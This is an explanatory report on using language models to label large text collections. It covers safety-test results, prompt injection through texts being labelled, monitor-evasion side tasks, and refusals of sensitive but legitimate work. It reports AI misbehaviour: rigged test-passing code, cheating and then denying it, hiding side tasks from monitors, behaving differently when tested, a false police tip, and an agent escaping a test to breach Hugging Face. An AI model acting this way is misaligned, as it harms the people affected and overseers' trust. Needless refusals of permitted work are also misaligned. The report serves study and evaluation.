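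Replacing the model can create a trend that doesn't exist. Suppose that threats stay at 10% of posts and recall stays at 80%, but the new model has a false-positive rate of 3% instead of 5%. The share of posts labelled as threats drops from 12.5% to 10.7% on the day of the switch, and a platform that had recently introduced a safety policy could easily credit the policy for the drop. To prevent this, the platform should run both models on the same posts before the old one becomes unavailable, and keep a set of posts with gold labels to test each new model.

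Some model changes are harder to notice because the model's name stays the same. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI's model names containing "latest" point to a new version whenever OpenAI updates the model. Suppliers can also remove settings. Baumann and colleagues set temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero so that others could repeat their work. Anthropic removed that setting from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026.

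Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend recording the exact model version, prompt, settings and date, and running the job several times to measure how much the results vary. They prefer open-weight models because a researcher can save a copy and run it again years later. However, a saved model will also repeat its mistakes. Three runs of the open-weight model Gemma 4 on political advertisements gave very consistent but low F1 scores, between 51.2 and 51.4.

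## Safety tests of small models and their larger counterparts

Anthropic's current small model, Haiku 5.5, turns down harmful requests about as often as the company's large models, but it is more easily tricked by instructions hidden in a text. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing in December 2026, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and the larger Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. But many of these tests involve models that can act on a computer, and those results matter much less for a model that only returns a label.

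### What a labelling model can do wrong

In a plain labelling job, the model only returns a word or two, so it can't send an email, delete a file or spend money. It can do harm only by giving a wrong label or none, for example by letting a threat through or getting the wrong account closed. A customer with such a job mainly needs to know whether the model treats different groups alike and whether a hostile text can change its own label. They also need to know whether the model will refuse unpleasant texts, which requires separate experiments.

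An agent is a model that can take actions, such as browsing websites, running code or sending messages. A classifier can easily be turned into an agent. A company that uses a small model to sort complaints may later let it write the apologies and issue the refunds, since it already reads every message. The company can then lose money directly if the model makes a mistake or is tricked, and the tests of agents apply to it.

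Developers also test whether a model will help someone who asks for something harmful, such as malware. The results are of little use in judging a model for a labelling job, because the customer writes all the requests.

### Haiku 4.5 in October 2025

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 compares the model with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and, on some tests, with the even larger Opus 4.1. All figures are for the models without extra filters.

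| Test | Better score | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests | Higher | 99.38% | 99.29% | 98.76% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Lower | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Bias test, answer stated in the text | Higher | 71.2% | 82.2% | 90.7% |
| Bias test, answer not stated | Higher | 98.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Hidden instructions resisted, operating a computer | Higher | 72.2% | 78.0% | not given |
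| Hidden instructions resisted, using software tools | Higher | 93.4% | 96.0% | not given |
| Rigged solutions to coding tasks | Lower | 6% | 1% | 14% |
| Rigged solutions to impossible tasks | Lower | 30% | 53% | 80% |

Haiku and Sonnet handled harmful requests equally well, while Opus did slightly worse, by more than the margins of error. Haiku's few lapses were mostly on scientific topics. When asked how to make the smallpox virus from scratch, it gave long caveats and then a general outline, which Anthropic judged far too vague to be dangerous. Haiku 3.5, the previous small model, refused that request, but it also refused 4.26% of harmless requests, including a question about the signs of radicalisation that parents should look out for.

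The bias test is the closest to labelling. Each question comes with a short passage about people from different social groups, and if the passage doesn't give the answer, the model should say that it can't tell. Haiku 4.5 did this well, but it got nearly three in ten questions wrong when the passage did give the answer. That was three times Opus 4.1's error rate and also higher than Haiku 3.5's. Its errors on these questions hardly favoured any group, so the likely cause is too much caution rather than prejudice. The same caution could lower recall in a labelling job. For example, the model could miss threats because it hesitates to say who threatened whom, even when the message makes it clear.

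In the rigged solutions, the model wrote code to pass the tests without solving the problem. Haiku did this more than Sonnet on the ordinary coding tasks and less on the impossible ones, where the honest response is to give up. Different rows of the table therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the small model is safer.

### A model that recognised the test

Anthropic used Sonnet 4.5 as an auditor to look for misaligned behaviour. It posed as users, invented situations and faked tool results, then graded 830 of the resulting conversations for lying, flattery, help with misuse and other faults. Haiku 4.5 scored slightly better overall than Sonnet 4.5 and much better than Haiku 3.5.

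However, in about 9% of the conversations, Haiku 4.5's output mentioned that it might be in a test, more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so Haiku's lead over Opus is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic also ran three more extreme scenarios, about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a financial crime, but decided not to report full results because Haiku's output referred to the artificial set-up so often.

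In the system card, Anthropic said it thought Haiku 4.5 was probably a slight improvement on Sonnet 4.5, but it was not confident in such a fine comparison. The Decoder went further and called Haiku 4.5 the safest Claude so far.

Anthropic assigned Haiku 4.5 to Level 2 of its safety standards, rather than the stricter Level 3, based on the model's abilities and not on these results. Level 3 is for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Haiku 4.5 scored no higher than Sonnet 4, a Level 2 model, on most of the relevant tests. Anthropic used only automated tests for this decision, without trials involving people or attempts by human experts to break the model.

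### Haiku 5.5 a year later

Anthropic published the following results for Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, again without the extra filters that it adds in its products.

| Test | Better score | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | Higher | 66.6% | 84.3% | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | Higher | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
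| Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts | Lower | 83.2% | 7.1% | not given | 1.0% |
| Secret side task completed unnoticed | Lower | not given | 6% | not given | 49% |

The coding test consists of 61 harmful requests, each run ten times. The gap between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 amounts to only two requests, and a different set of 61 could easily reverse it. Haiku's improvement since version 4.5 amounts to about eleven. Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of the sensitive but permitted security requests, up from 88.7%, so it did not become safer simply by refusing more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that Opus helped with permitted security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often.

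On more general harmful requests, Haiku 5.5 gave safe replies 99.71% of the time, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. It wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, compared with 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. A year earlier, Anthropic had measured Haiku 4.5's rate as 0.02%. The model was the same, so the test must have changed. Anthropic probably made the harmless questions harder to tell from harmful ones, and it ran the new test with the standing instructions from its consumer app. Scores from different years aren't comparable, even when the tests have similar names.

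Haiku 5.5 did worse than Haiku 4.5 in one area, long conversations about weapons. In tests through the API with no system prompt, a simulated user could steer it towards a harmful outcome more often. Labelling programs also use the API, but they supply their own instructions and don't usually hold conversations. Haiku 5.5 improved on elections, responding properly throughout 99% of long API conversations, up from 93% for Haiku 4.5.

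In the side-task test, Anthropic tells the model to secretly do something harmful, such as installing a backdoor in a computer system, while it does an ordinary job and an automated monitor watches. Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded undetected when the monitor could read its reasoning. On one test where the monitor could not see the reasoning, Opus 5.5 finished the side task unnoticed 49% of the time and Haiku 5.5 only 6%. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of the attempts it did make. Part of the small model's advantage is therefore that it is bad at deceiving the monitor, and that advantage may disappear after a few more improvements to the model.

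### Filters for hacking and biology

Anthropic bases the strictness of a model's filters partly on the model's ability. In a test of multi-stage hacking with the filters off, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, but an early version of Haiku 5.5 managed only 3.3%. Haiku 5.5's hacking filters are therefore looser than those on other recent Claude models, though stricter than Haiku 4.5's. Pogorelec explains that they allow more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's filters but still block penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Security professionals can apply to have the limits reduced.

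Haiku 5.5 has the same biology and chemistry filters as Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Only Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's other top models have broader limits. On four automated tests of weapons-related ability, Haiku 5.5 scored about as well as Sonnet 5, or better. The *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* describes a similar step at OpenAI. GPT‑5.5 Instant is the first of the company's quick-reply models that it treats as highly capable in hacking, biology and chemistry, with safeguards to match.

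These filters could block requests to label malware reports or lab protocols, and for security texts the risk is probably higher with a large model. Anthropic has deliberately set the filters on Opus 5.5 with a wide margin for now, while it works to reduce how many harmless requests they block. A trial on real texts would show whether the filters would interfere with a given job.

### Instructions hidden in strangers' texts

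The most important safety test for labelling is for prompt injection. The model receives the customer's instructions and the text to be labelled as one stream of tokens. Tags can mark where the text begins and ends, but nothing in the model's design prevents it from following instructions inside them. If a message contains a sentence addressed to the model, such as a claim that a moderator has already approved the message, the model may act on it.

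Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, uses the term "indirect" for attacks that arrive inside a document, web page or support ticket. These attacks are a risk for a platform sorting posts from the public, because the people with the strongest reason to change a label are the ones whose posts the platform wants to catch, and they can keep trying for free. A historian sorting a newspaper archive from 1900 doesn't face this risk.

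In the earlier example of a million messages, the model found 950 of the 1,000 real threats. Suppose 200 of the threats contain a hidden instruction that makes the model miss half of the ones it would otherwise flag. The model then finds 855. Recall falls from 95% to 85.5%, but accuracy over the whole million drops by only about 0.01 percentage points.

Anthropic's results changed more between generations on this type of attack than on any other. In 2025, Haiku 4.5 had some of the best scores among 25 model versions on a benchmark from Gray Swan. A year later, on another benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 83.2% of the time, compared with 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. Attacks on Haiku 5.5 succeeded most often when it operated a computer through its screen (24.4%), and much less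 often when it used software tools (4.0%) or did coding tasks (0.2%). Overall, attacks succeeded seven times as often against Haiku 5.5 as against Opus 5.5.

A second test used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models. On coding tasks, it succeeded in 58% of its attempts against Haiku 4.5 and in fewer than one in 1,000 against Haiku 5.5, a rate that matches Anthropic's best models. The comparison probably overstates Haiku 5.5's advantage, because the attacker has had no chance to adapt to it.

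Larger models are also vulnerable. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that GPT-6 Sol, which ranks above Luna, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which strangers' texts can contain. Attacks in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells security services, have succeeded against leading models from every supplier it covers, in office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

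These tests mostly count an attack as successful when an agent abandons its task or does something harmful, such as forwarding private messages. Getting a model to answer "harmless" instead of "threat" is a much smaller change in behaviour, so the resistance rates may not apply to classification. A customer can measure this by adding texts that contain instructions to give the wrong label to the gold-labelled test set.

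The design of the job also affects how much harm a hostile text can do. If the program accepts only labels from the list, the worst result of an attack is a wrong label. With 25 texts in one prompt, a single hostile text could change the labels of the other 24, which is another reason not to group items from the public. A cascade may not help, because a model that has followed a hostile text's instruction to label it harmless may well report high confidence. A fine-tuned encoder was never trained to follow instructions, so a sender can't control it by putting instructions in the text, but can still cause a wrong label by choosing different words.

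### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An agent can do harm even when nobody attacks it. In July 2026, Anthropic was using Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model submitted a tip, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes. The model claimed to remember a person "matching the description" near the street mentioned on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect.

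Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the case, alongside others in which Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server or got around a restriction to reach data that required payment. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effect and were much less serious than the break-ins during security tests that it disclosed in July and September. It has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

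Nine months before the tip, Haiku 4.5 had earned the best scores Anthropic had ever recorded in its automated test for misalignment. Even a model that behaves well 99.9% of the time will do something wrong about once in every thousand tasks, and small models are cheap enough to run on millions. One incident also can't show whether Opus would have left the form alone. The harm was possible because the list of forbidden actions was incomplete and the model had a live connection to the internet. A labelling model with the same gap in its instructions would only have put a web page in the wrong category.

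### Cheating in Gray Swan's tests

Gray Swan measures cheating by AI agents and keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each agent works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

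Almost none of this applies to a model that picks "complaint" or "refund" from a list, because it can't tamper with scoring or delete files. The test becomes relevant when a customer has an agent write the prompt, label 100,000 comments and report how accurate the labels are. The agent could copy the gold labels if it had access to them, or it could read only the first thousand comments and sort the rest by keyword.

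The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presents cheating as a sign of a wider problem, and research that Anthropic published in August gives this view some support. In that research, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But there is little sign that models that cheat are worse at labelling. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst cheater in the tracker, had the highest median score of all 19 language models in Ibrahim and Zaki's labelling experiment.

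### Whether smaller means less safe

Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon differ in generation as well as size, so the gap between them is weaker evidence against small models than it looks. A fairer comparison for Neon may be Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which cheated in 18.6% of runs. Google's flagship is Argon, so the names probably follow the weight of the elements, which would make Hydrogen the smallest of the family. If so, size accounts for the gap of about 10 points between Hydrogen and Neon, and newer training accounts for much of the 44-point gap between Hydrogen and 3.8 Flash.

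OpenAI's cheaper Sol model did only slightly worse than GPT-6.2 Astra. Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs and Astra in 0.8%. Sol's safeguards against requests about chemical weapons failed in 2.3% of single attempts, compared with 1.4% for Astra. GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, was the hardest of 24 models to break in a public contest that Gray Swan held in November. Safety figures are much harder to find for GPT-6 Luna and Google's Flash-Lite, the models that a labelling customer is most likely to buy, than for their larger counterparts.

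A model's supplier matters at least as much as its size. InternetUA gives a rate of 4.1% for both Opus 5.5 and the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2, and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. Good results in one test don't guarantee good results in another. When the British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks in July 2026, all five cheated and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

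"Less safe" can also mean that a model misbehaves more often or that it could do more damage. Small models don't consistently misbehave more often than larger ones, except that Anthropic's small models are easier to trick with hidden instructions. For now, small models could clearly do less damage, since a model that completes 3.3% of hacking challenges would be of little use to a criminal.

For a customer who uses a model to label text, the model's age may matter more than its size. A team that has measured Haiku 4.5's errors has good reason to keep using it, since switching models can distort comparisons over time. But keeping it is riskier if the texts come from the public, because attacks in one test succeeded 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, compared with 7.1% against its replacement.

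## Experiments on refusals when the texts to be labelled are sensitive

If a model refuses to label one hateful post in five, the measured share of hateful posts on a platform can be almost a fifth below the true share, even if every label the model gives is correct. Current models rarely refuse ordinary texts, but hate speech, malware, virology papers and posts about self-harm resemble the requests that suppliers train their models to refuse. Researchers have tested few labelling jobs of this kind. Most experiments on refusals involve requests for advice or rewriting, so they are more useful for predicting which texts cause refusals than how many labels a customer will lose.

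### Where a refusal comes from

During training, suppliers reward a model for declining harmful requests, and the model learns what they tend to look like. A prompt to label a hateful post contains the post itself, so it can look like a harmful request even though the customer only wants one word back. If a post is about self-harm, the model may reply to its author with sympathy and a helpline number, leaving the program without a label.

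A separate filter can also cause the block, by checking either the text before the model reads it or the reply before the customer receives it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) describes both kinds of safeguard. Clearer instructions may overcome a trained refusal but are less likely to get past a filter that reacts to the pasted text.

A model trained to refuse usually writes an apology, while a filter often returns an error code. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models by asking them to repeat texts. The Chinese company DeepSeek's service often returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and classed the request as invalid, although the format was correct. A labelling program that treats every error as a technical fault would retry a few times and then drop the post. Written explanations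 can also be misleading. In the first run, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals gave the text's length as the reason, although the requests exceeded no limit in OpenAI's documentation.

### What refusals do to a count

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 posts are hateful. A model refuses to label 20% of the hateful posts and 1% of the rest, and labels everything else correctly. That makes 100 refusals among the hateful posts and 95 among the others. The result depends on what the program does with those 195 posts:

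| Treatment of the 195 refusals | Posts counted as hateful | All posts counted | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 400 | 9,805 | 4.1% |
| Count them as harmless | 400 | 10,000 | 4.0% |
| Count them as hateful | 595 | 10,000 | 6.0% |
| Have people label them | 500 | 10,000 | 5.0% |

A program that reads the model's replies can easily mistake a refusal for a label. If it searches each reply for the word "hateful", it will count an apology for not assisting with hateful content as a hateful post. Leaving the refusals out of a test also hides the problem, because this model then scores 100%.

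At the wage and speed assumed earlier, having two people label all 195 refused posts would cost about $65. If only the total matters, they can label a random 50 for about $17, which would usually bring the estimate within a quarter of a percentage point of the truth.

A refusal loses more labels when a prompt holds many items. If one post that the model would refuse on its own makes it refuse the whole prompt, about 39% of prompts with 25 posts would return no labels.

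Refusals can also distort comparisons between groups. Khorramrouz and Levy asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B to write harmful texts about 41 groups of people, changing only the group named in each of 800 requests. Among religious groups, the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Most of the models also refused more often for transgender people than for men or women.

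Those models should have refused every request, and nobody has shown that refusals to label follow the same pattern. If they do, the effect could be large. For example, suppose 5% of the posts about each of two groups are hateful. A model refuses to label 20% of the hateful posts about the first group and 5% of those about the second, along with 1% of the harmless posts about each. Once the refused posts are dropped, 4.1% of the remaining posts about the first group are hateful, compared with 4.8% for the second. The group that the model's training protects more would therefore appear to receive less abuse.

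### Requests from cyber defenders

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 conversations in which the students asked a model for help. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. (The team counted evasive or very general advice as a refusal.)

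The models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused none of the requests about analysing logs, the task probably closest to bulk classification.

Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Avoiding these words would probably prevent only a small share of refusals, because the rates imply that about one conversation in twenty contained them and that those conversations accounted for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.83, compared with 0.57 for predictions based on trigger words and claims of authorisation together. The models seem to react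 to the general resemblance between defence and attack, which a customer can't edit out of the texts to be labelled.

Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help either. Requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team were refused more often than the others (21.8% against 11.6%). Students may have mentioned them more often in risky requests, but removing the claim from the same requests cut the refusal rate to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be authorised, so the models may have learned to associate the claim with attacks. A moderation team that opens its prompt by stating its good intentions should test whether this increases refusals.

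All three models date from 2024. Refusals have probably become rarer since then, as they did between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's tests of permitted security requests.

### Hateful memes and Somali answers

In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small model, to reason in steps and then decide whether each of 500 memes from a public test set was hateful. Of the 487 replies they could process, 144 (about 30%) were refusals. Some of the refused memes were harmless, including one that showed the actor Leonardo DiCaprio laughing.

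To find the cause, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent the image from each refused meme again, without the caption and with a neutral request to analyse it. The model refused 72 images and analysed the other 72. The researchers concluded that images had triggered half the refusals and captions the other half, and that two separate filters block memes before the model can process the image and caption together.

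The evidence for two filters is weak. The experiment did not test the captions alone, so the combination of image and words may have caused some of the refusals attributed to the captions. The refusals were also written apologies, which a model can produce without a filter. The 30% refusal rate is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much of a dataset a customer can lose.

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) used a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for labelling. Four small open-weight models each answered 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali. Sonnet then had to label each of the 800 answers as refused, complied or unclear. For 34 answers (4.25%), 12 in English and 22 in Somali, Anthropic's service returned a refusal signal instead of a label.

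Dahir, a native speaker of Somali, labelled the 34 answers by hand. All 12 of the English answers were refusals, so Sonnet had declined to label texts in which another model declined to help. The harmful request, which appeared next to the answer in the prompt, probably triggered this. Sonnet 4.5 has stricter weapons safeguards than Haiku 4.5, and 120 of the 800 items concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so a filter may have caused many of Sonnet's refusals.

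Dahir checked 74 of Sonnet's labels and agreed with all of them. But Sonnet declined to label three of the 30 Somali answers that complied with a harmful request, and two of the 97 that refused one. Those numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but a study that dropped the unlabelled answers would have lost 10% of the ones that complied, which it most needed to find.

### Whether small models refuse more

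No published experiment seems to compare how often a supplier's small and large models refuse to label the same sensitive texts. Ibrahim and Zaki's benchmark comes closest, but it doesn't show how many of Haiku 4.5's unusable replies on implicit hate were refusals.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which nine models had to rewrite hateful texts without the hate. It describes the refusals as "largely independent of model size". Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the set of texts. Mixtral, an open-weight model, had the lowest rate of the nine on one set (3.7%) and the highest on another (32.5%). The second set names social groups much more often, which may have triggered the refusals.

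Published rankings are therefore a poor way to choose a model that will refuse less. A trial is easy, because the customer only has to count the replies without a label, which doesn't require gold labels. At late-2026 list prices, running 500 texts through Haiku 5.5 costs about three cents, excluding any reasoning. The sample should include plenty of the worst material, because 500 random posts from the earlier example would contain only about 25 hateful ones, and the model would refuse about five of those.

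### Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, with almost all biology requests blocked, after its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. A small classifier checks requests, and the system sends any it flags to the less capable Opus 5, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. According to The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe*, users reported that harmless questions set off the filter and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

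The filter is also doing bulk classification, and the category it looks for is very rare, so even an accurate classifier would produce mostly false alarms. Anthropic deliberately made false alarms more frequent by adding a safety margin that covers requests that are very likely harmless, because it judged that blocking many honest users would do less harm than missing one dangerous request.

Anthropic announced a narrower filter on 7 August 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. After the change, questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology got through far more often, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design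 still went to Opus 5. Someone sorting virology abstracts may therefore have noticed little improvement.

For a labelling job, a fallback is much less serious than a refusal, because Opus 5 still returns a label. That label may even be better, since Opus 5 scored slightly higher on average than Fable 5.1 in Ibrahim and Zaki's tests. But one model then labels the virology abstracts and another labels the rest, so an apparent difference between the two sets may come from the models' different mistakes. The August change could also create a false trend in a job that ran through the summer, because it changed which model labelled many of the texts. Recording which model produced each label would make both problems easier to spot.

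### Hugging Face's attack logs

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first noticed the attack with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. Its staff then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the agent had done, including which passwords and keys it had touched and which of its actions were decoys.

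The team first tried leading models through the suppliers' paid services, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The job took hours, and the team says it would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

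Hugging Face doesn't name the models that failed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, mentions one American model, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the attacker was OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test.

The students in the competition met no refusals when they asked about logs, so the name of a task doesn't reliably predict whether a model will refuse it. Hugging Face was submitting large amounts of live attack code, and the students probably weren't. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused a team's security requests. One request was to scan a program called OpenWorker, which is closer to looking for a way to break in than to sorting a log.

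Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more critical, telling Forlini that defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged. His company's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the blocked requests were a real obstacle during an attack.

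### Ways around a refusal

The quickest remedy is to send the refused items to a different model. In the example of the 10,000 posts, labelling the 195 refused ones with Opus 5.5 would cost about 43 cents. The customer would no longer have one set of known error rates for all the labels, so the second model needs its own test. The second model may also refuse the same posts, and a larger model from the same supplier may have stricter filters.

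A decision model or a fine-tuned encoder can't write a refusal, because it can only return labels. However, a decision model may be less accurate, and an encoder needs labelled examples for training. Forcing a general model to choose from a list can also prevent written refusals, but the model may then choose a label almost arbitrarily, which turns the refusal into an error that nobody can see. Restricting the model to a list doesn't help if a separate filter blocks the request.

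Running an open-weight model locally avoids the supplier's filters and keeps the texts private, but it doesn't remove trained refusals. Aya 23, one of the small models in Dahir's study, refused 34% of 50 harmless requests in Somali. The user also needs suitable machines and people to run them, which take time to arrange. Hugging Face advises companies to have such a model ready before an attack, and *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) is a guide to setting one up. Some organisations may not be free to choose a Chinese model.

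Open-weight models can have weak safeguards against misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but acknowledge that the model's abilities can also help defenders. Weak safeguards hardly matter in a program that only returns labels, but they matter more if everyone in the organisation can use the same model for other things.

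A customer who wants to keep using a leading hosted model can apply for access with looser filters through a programme such as Anthropic's for life scientists. The customer must tell the supplier about the work and wait for a decision, so this option is little use to a company already under attack.

People can label whatever the models refuse, at about 33 cents per item under the earlier assumptions. With the same refusal rates, a job of a million posts would leave 19,500 unlabelled. Labelling them by hand would cost about $6,500, more than a hundred times the basic Haiku 5.5 bill. The work is also unpleasant, since about half of the refused posts would be hateful, compared with one in twenty in the whole collection.

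## Records of systems in use, with and without validation

OpenAI and the British government have each used a language model to sort a large body of real texts and published a comparison of the results with human judgement. In early 2025 the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that President Trump created, used such models to help choose contracts and research grants to cancel. There is no sign that DOGE compared the models' results with human judgement. Better models would have prevented some of the errors that followed, but probably not most of them.

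### A million private conversations

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is a study of about 1.1 million conversations sampled from May 2024 to mid-2025. Six of its seven authors worked at OpenAI. Models labelled one message from each conversation. GPT-5 mini, a small model, assigned every type of label except one, which came from the larger GPT-5.

No researcher read the messages. A program first removed names and other identifying details. The model then received each message with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, because a message such as "10 more" means nothing on its own. The team truncated each message to 5,000 characters because very long inputs can make labels less consistent. In one prompt, they asked the model whether the message was likely to be part of someone's paid work, and allowed only the answers 1 and 0. They also told it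 not to follow any instructions in the conversation, a sensible precaution when nearly every text in the collection is a request to an AI.

The labels showed that 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. The labels were not used to make decisions about individual users.

Protecting privacy in this way also ruled out the most direct test, having people label some of the same messages. The team instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. xinli95 reproduces the results in *Inter-Annotator Agreement*. Agreement scores run from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

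| Label | Items | Agreement between people | Model's agreement with the people's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to work or not | 149 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 149 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Topic | 149 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Type of work activity | 100 | 0.37 | not given |
| User's satisfaction with the answer | 149 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The two columns measure different things, so the model's higher scores in the first three rows don't show that it labels better than people. A majority vote cancels out individual mistakes, so almost any competent labeller will agree with the majority more often than with one other person. A fair comparison would score each person against the majority of the others. The sample is also small, so the true agreement for the work label could plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.92.

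Even so, the share of work messages probably did fall. Suppose the model recognises 92% of work messages and wrongly counts 8% of the others as work, which roughly fits an agreement of 0.83. The reported fall from 47% to 27% would then reflect a true fall from about 46% to 23%, so the errors would make the change look slightly smaller than it was. They could have created a false trend only if the error rates had shifted during the year, and the team reduced that risk by labelling every month's messages with the same model.

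For user satisfaction, Chatterji and colleagues report that good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one in July 2025, based on how users reacted in their next message. But the model's labels barely matched the human majority, even though this was the only label the larger model produced. The people barely agreed with each other either. The team also compared the label with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that some users give, which is a better test because the ratings come from the users themselves. OpenAI has not published the prompt.

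Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical review, praises the study's team for publishing its other prompts but objects to the small test and the vague categories. The reviewer invented a conversation that was about work until a casual remark at the end, and the work prompt returned 0 (not work). Whether that is an error depends on whether the label describes the message or the conversation, and the team had deliberately chosen something in between. One of the study's authors, writing at forklightning, calls classifying messages "an art rather than a science" and explains that some people use ChatGPT in one endless conversation that jumps between topics.

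Other projects have since reused these prompts. OpenAI applied them to 100,000 messages a month, up to December 2025, for a public set of statistics called Signals. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used them without a new human check, on the grounds that the earlier work had validated them. That is risky because a prompt that works on one collection of messages may work less well on another.

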